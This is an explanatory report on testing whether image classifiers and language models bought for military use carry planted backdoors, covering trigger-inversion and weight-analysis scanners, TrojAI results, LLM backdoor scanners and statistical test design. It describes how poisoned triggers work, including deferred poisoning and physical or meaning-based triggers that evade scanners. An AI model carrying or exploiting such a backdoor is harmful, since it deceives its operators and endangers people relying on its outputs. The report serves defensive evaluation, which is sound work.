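Neural Cleanse multiplies the median distance, 8, by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, then divides each distance by the result. Civilian trucks score 158 / 11.9 = 13.3, far above the usual limit of 2. The next highest score is 1.5, for military trucks.

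This outlier test can't work on a model with only two classes, such as the classifier of military and civilian trucks from the first example. Two patch sizes always lie equally far from their median, so both classes score 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67, even if one patch covers 14 pixels and the other 14,000. The buyer would have to compare the patches with those found in clean reference models instead.

The patch counts as evidence if it works on new pictures and fails on clean models, even if it doesn't look like an orange diamond.

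The search takes a lot of computing. If the trigger may work on only one kind of object, the tester has to search every pair of classes, and a model with 100 classes has 9,900 of them. Researchers from Purdue University cut the scanning time by 62–99% with a method called K-Arm, which concentrates the computation on the classes where the patch is shrinking fastest. Object detectors take longer to scan because they can find many objects in one picture. Older scanners took about 50 hours per model on average in a TrojAI round that allowed ten minutes. Purdue's scanner for object detectors, ODSCAN, cut this to a few hundred seconds.

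Trigger inversion also assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. A photo filter that changes every pixel breaks that assumption, and a tarpaulin over a gun truck might too, because it is large and hangs differently each time. Later methods search instead for small changes in the network's internal features. One of these, FeatureRE, reached a detection accuracy of 93% in its developers' own tests, which included triggers that changed a picture's style.

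### How TrojAI tested the detectors

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Its scenario was an organisation that had bought a model and wanted an automatic tool to check it. NIST and other test teams built the models and ran the competition, and teams from universities and companies wrote the detectors.

Over the programme, the testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. There were 6,790 image classifiers, 6,882 smaller text models, 2,568 models for cybersecurity tasks, 1,912 agents trained by trial and error in simulated worlds, 918 object detectors and 194 large language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the last year, the teams also tried to remove backdoors, a problem Reese and colleagues still consider unsolved.

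In a typical round, the testers divided the models into training, test and holdout sets, published the training set, and kept the other two secret. Each team sent its detector as software to NIST, which ran it on the hidden models in a virtual machine without internet access. Nobody could inspect a hidden model or adjust the detector during the run.

Teams could overfit even to a secret test set, because they could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, see its score and keep whatever raised it. The testers used the holdout set to check for this. They also published fewer training models as the programme went on, and in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored model, because a buyer is unlikely to have hundreds of examples.

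### What the detectors found

The table gives AUROC scores that Reese and colleagues report for various tasks.

| Task and round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification, February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment of short texts, April 2021 | – | 0.94 |
| Answering questions about a text, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
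| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents in a simulated lava world, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 (related method) |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, early 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

For the agents, the team in the last column measured how strongly small changes in what an agent saw affected its choices, instead of reconstructing a trigger.

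The two object-detection rounds help explain when weight analysis works. The models in the first round shared one dataset and two designs, so the published models used to train a classifier were much like the hidden ones. The second round mixed several datasets and designs, and the score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while the score for trigger inversion fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. A buyer with one unfamiliar model from a new supplier faces conditions more like those of the second round.

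The perfect score for language models comes from a hidden test set of only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors and the detector found all six, its true detection rate could be as low as about 61%, at 95% confidence. The triggers and planted answers were fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem because attackers can use abstract ideas or the course of a conversation as triggers. That test round had no such triggers, so the perfect score doesn't contradict their view.

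A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 still makes many errors. By the same bell-curve estimate used for AutoDetect, a tester could catch about 85% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging about 15% of clean ones. As with poisoned pictures, an alarm is less likely to be correct where backdoors are rarer than in TrojAI.

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks poisoned models above clean ones. TrojAI also calculated cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes and comes to 0.69 for a detector that always answers "50%". The weight analysis of botnet models had a cross-entropy of 0.97, so its stated probabilities were worse than answering "50%" every time, although it ranked the models better than chance. In one round of image classifiers, a team had an AUROC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19. If a detector reports a 97% probability of a backdoor, the buyer should believe that figure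 only with evidence that about 97% of the detector's earlier 97% warnings were right.

Scores from one round often didn't carry over to the next, even for the same task. NIST tested detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds, all on image classification, on the models from all three. One team's third-round detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the second and fourth. Another team's second-round detectors worked a little on third-round models and poorly on fourth-round ones. Its later detectors carried over better, so the teams did learn something general. The method for agents also kept an AUROC of 0.98 without tuning when the testers randomised the lava world.

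A detector's performance also depends on its settings. For models that answer questions about a text, one form of weight analysis scored 0.97 with the weights in their original order and 0.81 with the weights sorted. A buyer who knows only the method's name can't tell which score to expect.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

A model can have something very like a backdoor even if no attacker planted one. If nearly all the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may learn that grass means "cow", and somebody could exploit this by putting another animal on grass. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans.

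Suppose most civilian trucks in the training data have yellow number plates. Trigger inversion might then find that a small yellow rectangle makes the model classify any truck as civilian. It would be a mistake to treat this as proof of sabotage, but an enemy could still exploit the weakness by painting yellow rectangles on its military trucks. The buyer needs to know about the weakness in either case, but whether the supplier is to blame depends on its origin.

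Poor accuracy also caused false alarms throughout TrojAI. If a model already mistakes many vans for civilian trucks, a tiny patch may be enough to make it misclassify the rest, and the search will find a suspiciously small trigger. Adversarial patches, a form of evasion that also works on clean models, have a similar effect. The testers tried to reduce both problems by making their models accurate and hard to fool. That made the competition fairer, but ordinary commercial models may be less carefully trained and could well produce more false alarms than the TrojAI models did.

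Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It first finds the neurons that distinguish two classes, such as vans and civilian trucks, by swapping their activations until the model confuses the classes. It then finds the neurons that the suspected trigger acts through. If the two groups largely overlap, the trigger probably imitates an ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this step improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% and another scanner's by 17–41%.

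Clean reference models can also help, but only if they were trained on the same unpoisoned data as the suspect model. A reference model trained on other pictures may never have learned the shortcut about yellow plates, so the suspect model would look poisoned by comparison even if it were clean. A buyer without the training data often can't rule this out.

Weak backdoors are hard to tell from natural ones. ODSCAN found that patches could fool clean object detectors more than 50% of the time. The triggers it reconstructed from real backdoors often worked only 50–70% of the time, so it also had to compare the model's confidence in each object. Liezenga and colleagues' attacks on military vehicle detectors worked about half the time at best, and backdoors that weak could easily be mistaken for natural ones.

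A narrow trigger can also make a backdoor harder to detect. A team from Indiana University measured how far a backdoored model's task differs from a clean model's, and showed that in an ideal case the difference can't exceed the share of triggered inputs in the data the backdoored model effectively learned from. A trigger that works on any vehicle and in slightly altered forms makes the difference larger than one that works only in its exact form on a single type of truck. An attacker who wants a trigger to work despite dust and odd camera angles may therefore have to make the backdoor easier to detect.

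### Scanning open-weight language models

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so a buyer can run and inspect the models freely. Backdoor triggers are still harder to search for in text than in pictures, because a search can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace a word with another word. For text classifiers, TrojAI teams worked around this by searching over weighted mixtures of all the words in the vocabulary, then pushing the mixture towards a single word. Purdue's PICCOLO reached an AUROC of about 0.9 this way across 3,839 models.

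A classifier has a short list of possible answers, but a language model can write almost anything, so the tester doesn't know which output to search for. Purdue's scanner for language models, BAIT, therefore tries to reconstruct the planted answer rather than the trigger. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer, appending it to a number of harmless prompts and checking whether the model continues them with the same words and unusual confidence. In the team's tests on 125 models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, against 0.61 for other methods. It needs the planted answer to be a fixed text, so it isn't suited to a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways.

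Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that needs only the model files. It relies on the tendency of fine-tuned models to memorise their poison:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write whatever comes next. Do this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words. A poisoned model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
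2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and score it by how much the model behaves as if the string were a trigger.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts p:

L(x) = average of [ γ × L_attention + δ × L_entropy + ζ × L_divergence ]

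A low score makes the string x suspicious. The symbols γ, δ and ζ are weights. The attention term is low if the model pays little attention to x while processing the rest of the prompt, as if it handled the trigger separately. The entropy term falls when the model's next-word predictions become more certain. The divergence term falls when the model's normal answer to the prompt becomes unlikely.

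Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves by fine-tuning. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a hostile sentence and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 21% at 95% confidence.

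The scanner's search for candidates needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its final step does, although the scanner as a whole is described as needing none. That step uses one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code. To find a model that understates enemy troop numbers, the buyer would first have to think of that behaviour and write a way to measure it.

Imprecise triggers also help the scanner. In the smallest models, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so finding part of a trigger can be enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data alone made backdoors more precise. The Microsoft team also did not test backdoors planted in pretraining, which the model may not have memorised as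 well by the time a buyer receives it.

BAIT does worse in their comparison than in Purdue's own tests. On three groups of models, they report detection rates of 43%, 77% and 92% for BAIT, and 67%, 83% and 100% for their own scanner. The BAIT figures need checking because they can't be shares of the 6 or 12 models listed for each group. Both teams also tested their own method against a competitor's, which is a good reason to wait for independent results.

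Neither scanner is designed for triggers that depend on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step of the Microsoft scanner on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The complete scanner wasn't tested, but it can only score triggers that it has collected. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the tester knows the planted behaviour and wants to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A military attacker might well prefer a trigger that depends on meaning, such as any report about a particular border crossing.

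Weight analysis is also possible for small language models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights, without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors he tested, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. He fixed the rule before building these backdoors, so he is unlikely to have tuned it to fit them. But both models he used have only a few hundred million parameters, and his rules failed against attackers who adapted to them. A clean model also has a top-ranked token, so a buyer would need to know what scores are normal for clean models.

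Other scanners had trouble with clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner first tried on three poisoned and five clean models. The scanner rated clean models "suspicious" because they contained some anomalies, and during development a harmless tutorial on a text encoding also set off an alarm. Eight models are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 5.2–7.6% on unpoisoned models of a newer type, which fill in missing words in several steps instead of writing from left to right. Buyers should ask whether such a rate is a share of models or of inputs. If it is a share of inputs, a rate of 5.2% means about 52 false alarms for every 1,000 prompts given to a clean model.

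Another approach is to train a suspect model to output the trigger it responds to. *From Poisoned to Aware* does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for useful answers. The training changes the model, so a buyer should try it on a copy.

Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can find some backdoors. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that nobody can guarantee a model is free of them. Buyers can still find out which simpler backdoors their scanner would miss by planting a few in copies of a comparable model, running the scanner on those copies and on clean ones, and counting its misses and false alarms before scanning the model they bought.

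## Designing a test that separates poisoning from ordinary degradation

Data checks and scanners look for traces of poisoning. Testers can also measure performance directly by running the suspect truck classifier and a clean reference model in the same dusty conditions and comparing how much accuracy each loses.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, calls this kind of comparison differential testing. Testers compare the outputs of similar implementations and treat inconsistencies as signs of faulty behaviour. The manual gives differential testing as an example of a suitable method but doesn't explain how to set it up.

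### Three factors, eight cells

The test varies the model (reference or suspect), the conditions (benign or degraded) and the trigger (absent or present), which gives eight combinations, or cells. In the invented results below, each cell holds 400 independent pictures of military trucks, and the trigger is an orange diamond that makes the suspect model classify the trucks as civilian.

| Model | Benign, no trigger | Degraded, no trigger | Benign, trigger | Degraded, trigger |
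| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 94% | 82% | 93% | 81% |
| Suspect | 93% | 71% | 40% | 55% |

All the pictures show military trucks because the attacker wants to disguise those. If half showed civilian trucks, which the model would still classify correctly, even a perfect backdoor would leave accuracy near 50%. Accuracy on civilian trucks has to be measured separately, because a model that called every truck military would score 100% on these pictures.

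The cells should differ only in the three factors. If the dusty pictures also show trucks at twice the distance, testers can't tell how much of the loss came from the dust. Filming the same trucks from the same positions on clear and dusty days mostly avoids this. Both models should also be tested in the form that will be used in the field. If compression for field hardware lowers a model's score in dust by four points, and testers compress only the suspect model, they add four points to the difference that are unrelated to poisoning.

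### Measuring the extra loss

The extra loss is the suspect model's drop minus the reference model's drop, both measured without the trigger:

extra loss = (93 − 71) − (94 − 82) = 22 − 12 = 10 percentage points

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. Subtracting the reference model's 12 points removes the degradation that a comparable clean model would suffer anyway.

Chance could still explain some of the remaining 10 points. An accuracy of p measured on n pictures has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the four variances add up:

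standard error = √[(0.94 × 0.06 + 0.82 × 0.18 + 0.93 × 0.07 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 400] ≈ 3.4 points

The 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 3.4, or about 3 to 17 points. It excludes zero, so chance in the choice of pictures is an unlikely explanation for the extra loss. But the interval is too wide to show whether the loss is large enough to matter, since a loss of 3 points might not be and a loss of 17 would be.

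Testers should do this calculation before they collect pictures. If the true extra loss is 10 points, a test of this size has about an 83% chance of producing an interval above zero. If it is 5 points, testers would need about 1,400 pictures per cell for an 80% chance.

Video makes it easy to overestimate the amount of evidence because frames from the same clip tend to give similar results. If the 400 pictures in each cell are really 40 clips of ten frames, and results within a clip have a correlation of 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5. The interval then runs from about −6 to 26, which includes zero, so the result is inconclusive.

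Testing both models on the same 400 scenes in both conditions usually makes the estimate of extra loss more precise. The testers score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, calculate the extra loss for each scene, and average the 400 values. Scenes that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels out. If the 400 values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval narrows to about 5 to 15 points.

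The result also depends on the unit. Some statisticians would compare the odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. In dust, the reference model's odds fall from 15.7 to 4.6, a factor of 3.4, and the suspect's fall from 13.3 to 2.4, a factor of 5.4. The second factor is 1.6 times the first, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.8 to 3.0, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The 1,600 answers that look convincing in percentage points are therefore inconclusive in odds. The odds are noisy because the benign cells contain only 24 and 28 wrong answers.

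Percentage points are more useful for a decision about fielding because they show how many more trucks would be misread, in this case 10 in every 100. Odds are a good check when the two models start from very different scores. The testers should choose the unit in advance, or they may be tempted to report whichever gives the answer they expected. When the two units lead to different conclusions, as here, collecting more pictures is better than arguing about which unit is right.

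### What an extra loss can mean

Some poison is designed to produce exactly this pattern. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, describe an attack that leaves accuracy normal during training and validation but makes the model unusually sensitive to noise. The attacker changes pixels slightly and leaves the labels alone. For a small disturbance h to a picture x, the loss is roughly

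loss(x + h) ≈ loss(x) + slope × h + ½ × curvature × h²

The attack aims to keep loss(x) about the same as in a clean model while increasing the curvature. On an undisturbed picture, h is zero, so the curvature has no effect and the developer's test looks normal. If the curvature is four times as large, the last term adds four times as much loss for the same noise.

He and colleagues applied 1,000 samples of random noise to one picture. The clean model's loss mostly rose by between 0 and 2, and the poisoned model's by between 0 and 8. With the usual loss function, a rise of 2 divides the probability the model gives to the correct label by about 7, and a rise of 8 divides it by about 3,000. One picture is only an illustration, and artificial noise differs from dust. The attack also assumes access to the entire training set, so an insider or a supplier is better placed to carry it out than somebody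 posting pictures online. Still, the result shows why testers should measure extra loss even if they have no trigger to look for.

Honest mistakes in training data can look like poisoning. Models that score better on familiar data usually also score better on unfamiliar data, but testers can't always rely on this instead of testing in field conditions such as dust. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions in which the relationship reverses. They trained more than 400 models to sort satellite images into 30 classes, using training data in which the region of the world gave a misleading clue to the label. They also corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models trained until they had memorised every label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar images had lower accuracy on the shifted test set. Without the corrupted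 labels, the usual relationship held. It also held, more weakly, when training stopped before the models had memorised every label.

Their explanation, which they prove for a simple linear classifier, is that a model can memorise a wrong label only by relying on irrelevant details, such as a patch of gravel or the tint of the sky. Each detail has a small weight, but there can be very many. If new conditions shift k of these details in a harmful direction, their combined effect grows in proportion to k, while random variation grows only with √k. With 100 details, the combined effect is therefore ten times larger relative to random variation than with one. Sanyal and colleagues also found that more training data can make this worse, because at the same rate of wrong labels there are more of them to memorise.

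A supplier with careless annotators could therefore deliver a model with an extra loss of 10 points even if no attacker was involved. If retraining with an earlier stop removes the extra loss, memorised labels are a likely cause, but that doesn't show who got the labels wrong or why. The testers would have to check the labelling records to find that out.

It can also help to examine each condition separately, because a trigger may itself be a condition, such as snow. Testers may then file pictures that contain the trigger under "no trigger". An extra loss of 1 point in dust, 2 in rain and 30 in snow would suggest either a backdoor triggered by snow or a specific gap in the training data. The average of the three, 11, would hide this difference.

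### When bad conditions hide the trigger

The right half of the table tests for a backdoor. The effect of the trigger is the accuracy that the suspect loses when the diamond appears, minus what the reference loses:

- in benign conditions, (93 − 40) − (94 − 93) = 52 points, with a 95% interval of about 46 to 58;
- in degraded conditions, (71 − 55) − (82 − 81) = 15 points, with an interval of about 6 to 24.

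The reference model's near-indifference to the diamond matters. It makes it unlikely that an orange diamond simply confuses truck classifiers.

On marked trucks, the suspect model does 15 points *better* in dust than in clear weather. Anyone who calculated the extra loss from these pictures alone would get (40 − 55) − (93 − 81) = −27 points and might conclude that the suspect was the more robust model. The likely reason is that dust covers the diamond. If the model still got 40% right when the diamond was visible and 71% when it wasn't, a diamond visible in about 52% of the dusty pictures would produce the observed score:

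0.52 × 40% + 0.48 × 71% ≈ 55%

The testers can check this by having people mark the pictures in which they can see the diamond, then scoring the model separately on the marked and unmarked pictures. If accuracy is just as low on the unmarked pictures, either the model can detect the diamond better than people can, or something else in those pictures is causing the errors.

Searching for a trigger only in bad weather is thus a poor plan. It makes sense to look for candidate triggers in clear pictures first, where they are easiest to see, and then measure the promising ones in every condition, because *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) reports that some networks' attack success rates were much higher on artificially corrupted pictures than on clean ones.

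### Testing without a clean twin

The best reference model would have the same design, training procedure and data as the suspect model, minus any poison. Buyers seldom have such a model, and what they can conclude from the test depends on which substitute they use.

Retraining on vetted data comes closest to separating the two. Say the suspect model learned from 20,000 pictures and the testers discard 2,000 of doubtful origin. The new model might degrade differently just because it has less data, so the testers should also train models on the full set minus 2,000 pictures chosen at random. If removing the doubtful pictures reduces the performance drop in dust and removing random ones doesn't, the doubtful pictures caused at least part of the drop. This is good evidence about cause, though not about intent. But vetting may miss the poison. Both the suspect and the retrained model would then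 contain it and degrade by about the same amount, so the suspect would look clean. The same thing happens if both start from the same poisoned pretrained model.

Testers need the developer's cooperation to do any of this. The Department of Defense makes the program manager responsible for giving test organisations access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. It also has testers help shape contracts so they can obtain trained parameters and training settings. If a buyer leaves this access out of the contract, the supplier may treat the data as a trade secret.

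Fine-tuning a copy of the suspect model on clean data is cheaper, but the copy may keep the backdoor, as it did in experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses a "pseudo-benign" model, built from the defender's own clean data, to remove backdoors from models that process pictures and text. Its tests include cases where that clean data doesn't match the attacker's, as is normal for a buyer. Such a stand-in may be good enough for repair but not for measuring extra accuracy loss, which also requires it to lose accuracy in dust as a clean model would.

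Using another supplier's model as the reference requires no training, but that model may have a different design and have learned from different pictures, perhaps including more dusty ones. An extra loss of 10 points shows that the suspect model is less robust than the competing product, which is worth knowing before a purchase, but it is very weak evidence of poisoning. Testing models from several suppliers gives a range of normal losses. This kind of reference works better for the trigger half of the test. Dusty training pictures can explain why one model performs better in dust, but it is harder to think of an innocent reason why an orange diamond should make one model lose 53 points and three competitors almost none. One possible innocent reason is a natural shortcut in the suspect model's training data. Models from suppliers who used the same public dataset may also share the same poison.

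Testers can check whether the test would detect poisoning by using seeded models, which they have poisoned deliberately. They train clean models and poison some of them in isolation, using known triggers and known numbers of false examples. They should confirm that each backdoor works before giving all the models to colleagues who don't know which are poisoned. If the test flags ten out of ten seeded models, its detection rate for that kind of poison is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. If it also clears ten out of ten clean models, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

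Planting 20, then 50, then 200 false labels shows how many it takes for the test to detect poisoning. Testers could then report that the suspect model passed a test that usually catches 200 mislabelled trucks but usually misses 20. The pass would be some evidence against poisoning at the larger scale, but only by attacks similar to the planted ones.

### Why one training run isn't enough

The interval of 3 to 17 points accounts only for the random choice of test pictures. Training also involves chance, because developers start from random parameters and shuffle the data. Two clean models trained on the same pictures can therefore score the same in clear weather and differ by several points in dust.

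Testers therefore need several reference models. With k of them, tested on the same number of pictures as the suspect, the range in which another clean model's drop should fall 95% of the time is

average drop ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here s is the standard deviation of the k drops, and t is a value from a standard table that allows for the small number of runs. The formula assumes that the drops follow a bell curve. These invented cases both have an average drop of 12 points:

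| Drops of five clean models (points) | s | Range for another clean model | Suspect's drop of 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9, 11, 12, 13, 15 | 2.2 | about 5 to 19 | Outside the range |
| 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 | 4.7 | about −2 to 26 | Inside the range |

In the second case, the suspect could easily be a clean model from an unlucky training run. Testers with only one reference model, which happened to lose 12 points, would have no way to know this.

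The margin falls from 15.6 times s with two reference models to 3.0 times with five and 2.4 times with ten. A simpler method, which doesn't assume a bell curve, is to check whether the suspect has the largest drop. If the suspect is as clean as the k reference models, and all the models come from the same training procedure, the chance that its drop is the largest is 1/(k + 1). That chance is 17% with five reference models, which isn't strong evidence, and 5% with 19.

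If the testers have the suspect model's training data, they can also repeat its training. Suppose they train five models on the full data and five on the vetted data, and both groups vary as widely as the second case in the table. An average difference of 10 points would then have a 95% interval of about 3 to 17, so ten runs could be enough to tell the two datasets apart, even though comparing one model from each group could not. A freshly trained copy would not show tampering that happened after the original training, so the testers still have to test the file they received.

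Ten or twenty training runs may take a few days for a truck classifier, but no buyer can afford even one full pretraining run for a large language model. The buyer of a language model therefore has to choose between other suppliers' models and small seeded ones.

### What random sampling can miss

Suppose the suspect model completes 300 randomly chosen trials without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a serious failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, so 3,000 such trials would lower it to 0.1%.

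The limit applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. If all 300 trials took place on dry roads in daylight, they put no limit on the failure rate at night.

Rare triggers are a worse problem. If a trigger appears in 1 of 10,000 scenes, the chance that at least one of 3,000 random trials contains it is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Testers would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the poisoned behavior at least once. Even then, they might see it only once or twice, among perhaps 2,000 ordinary errors if the model is 93% accurate.

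An enemy also controls how often the trigger appears. An orange diamond painted on a truck may appear by chance in 1 of 10,000 scenes filmed in peacetime, but on the first day of a war it could be on every truck in the column. A failure rate measured by random sampling predicts future failures only if future scenes resemble the sample, and an attacker may deliberately make them differ.

A deliberate search needs far fewer pictures. The testers can list 50 candidate markings from the threat model, the data checks and the scanners' results, and test each on 20 pictures of military trucks in clear conditions. A model with 93% accuracy makes an average of 1.4 errors on 20 ordinary pictures, but 12 if the marking triggers a backdoor that cuts accuracy to 40%. If the testers investigate any marking that causes seven or more errors, they have about a 99% chance of catching the one that triggers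 the backdoor. If all 50 markings are harmless, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1.4%. The testers then check any marking that reaches the threshold against the reference models and on new pictures.

The search needs 1,000 pictures instead of 30,000, but it works only if the attacker's marking is on the list. Combinatorial testing, which the Department of Defense also gives as an example of a suitable method, makes the list more systematic by covering the interactions between chosen factors. Twelve shapes in five colours at three positions on the truck make 180 combinations, or 3,600 pictures at 20 each. A test that varied only one factor at a time would miss a backdoor that needs a shape and a colour together. Combinatorial testing would still miss a backdoor that used a shape outside the chosen twelve.

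Random trials are still the right way to measure the extra loss and the model's ordinary error rate, and they sometimes reveal failures that nobody thought to list.

### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

The manual supports much of this design. It requires an independent test set with unfamiliar examples and has the program manager appoint a trusted agent to help maintain the test data. The set should also grow over time. Test plans must specify whether anyone retrains the model during test events. If the model changes between the clear days and the dusty ones, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of dust.

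Under the manual, tests of the model as a separate component "may include" its performance under adversarial attack. Live fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is, must include data poisoning and evasion. Testers must also consider the effects of compression. The manual doesn't prescribe a clean reference model, a number of training runs or a sample size, so a program could follow it and still be unable to distinguish poisoning from ordinary degradation.

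DoD Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. In December 2024, the Department of Defense wrote that it would update the manual when test procedures for them had matured. There is no sign that it has done so. The department, now called the Department of War, lists changes to its manuals up to July 2026 in *DoW Issuances*, but none to 5000.101. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which wrote the manual, still presents the December 2024 version in *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* also shows no later change to the instruction on which the manual is based.

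The department may revise its test policies. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, has made 13 recommendations for changing them, including involving testers earlier and testing more iteratively. The department agreed fully with seven and partly with five. Officials also told the GAO that they had been developing guidance on generative AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). As of February 2026, the responsible AI division had filled three of its ten positions.

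The existing rules may not be applied. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary critical of the Pentagon's approach, describes a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, and a mandate to adopt the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. Thirty days would be tight for the truck classifier test, which includes dusty days and ten training runs. The commentary also reports that DOT&E lost about half its staff in May 2025 and has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list.

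The Pentagon is looking for tools that could speed this up. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a request from its Defense Innovation Unit for a test system that works with any supplier's AI. The system would simulate "operational stress and network degradation" reproducibly and run automated attacks, including adversarial prompts. Stress in the degraded cells must be reproducible so that both models face the same conditions. But adversarial prompts attack a model through its input, and the request as Peck describes it mentions neither poisoned training data nor clean models for comparison.

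## Choosing the field conditions to test

The eight-cell test compares benign conditions with degraded ones, so testers have to decide what "degraded" should include. A month of missions may bring night, rain, smoke, jamming and a software update. Any of these can lower a clean model's accuracy and change what a backdoor does. Dust can hide a trigger, snow can act as one, and distance may weaken a backdoor by making its trigger look smaller than it did in training.

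| Condition | How to simulate it | What to record live as a check | Possible effect on a backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range | Shrink the vehicle in the picture | The same truck at measured distances | Weakens a trigger learned at one size |
| Viewing angle | Render a 3D model from all sides | A truck driving in a circle | Hides a marking on the far side |
| Light and heat | Change brightness, or pixel values for a thermal camera | One scene at dawn, noon and night | Weakens, hides or activates |
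| Dust, rain, snow | Add particles and reduce contrast | The same positions in bad weather | Hides small markings, or activates |
| Blur and compression | Blur and recompress clear frames | Video from a moving vehicle over the real radio link | Weakens fine patterns more than large objects |
| Camouflage and decoys | Paste in or render nets and dummies | Real nets and dummies | Covers the trigger, or supplies it |
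| Jamming and lost links | Drop, delay or corrupt recorded data | A jammer on a test range, or an unplugged link | Hides or alters a trigger in the data |
| Quantization and other compression | Convert a copy of the model | The converted model on field hardware | Weakens, removes or activates |
| Fine-tuning after delivery | Fine-tune a copy | Every real update | Weakens, leaves intact or activates |
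| New equipment, terrain or mixed traffic | Render or composite new scenes | Exercises in unfamiliar places | Activates a trigger missing from peacetime data |

Simulation is cheap, but testers need to compare it with live recordings, and equal averages aren't enough. Suppose the reference model reads 83% of trucks correctly in simulated dust and 82% of the same trucks correctly in real dust. Even if the two sets of errors had nothing to do with each other, the model would be right both times or wrong both times on

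0.83 × 0.82 + 0.17 × 0.18 ≈ 71%

of the trucks. Agreement near 71% therefore means that the simulated dust makes the wrong trucks difficult. Agreement near 95% would be a good sign. Testers should repeat the comparison with a seeded model and its trigger, because a simulation can get the loss of accuracy right and still get the effect of dust on a small painted mark wrong.

### Range, angle and light

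Early experiments with physical triggers used faces. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) used real sunglasses and reading glasses, photographed from several angles, and found the reading glasses harder to use as triggers. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects, such as sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. They trained three face-recognition networks on data that was 25% poisoned. On one network, six of the objects worked as triggers 98–100% of the time, and the earrings worked 69% of the time.

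The earrings failed because of their position. When the researchers digitally moved them onto the face, their success rate rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face cut their success rate from 99% to 81%. The networks had learned to rely more on the middle of the face than on its edges. Position may also matter for a vehicle classifier that relies on the shape of the hull, so testers should try a candidate marking in several places on the truck.

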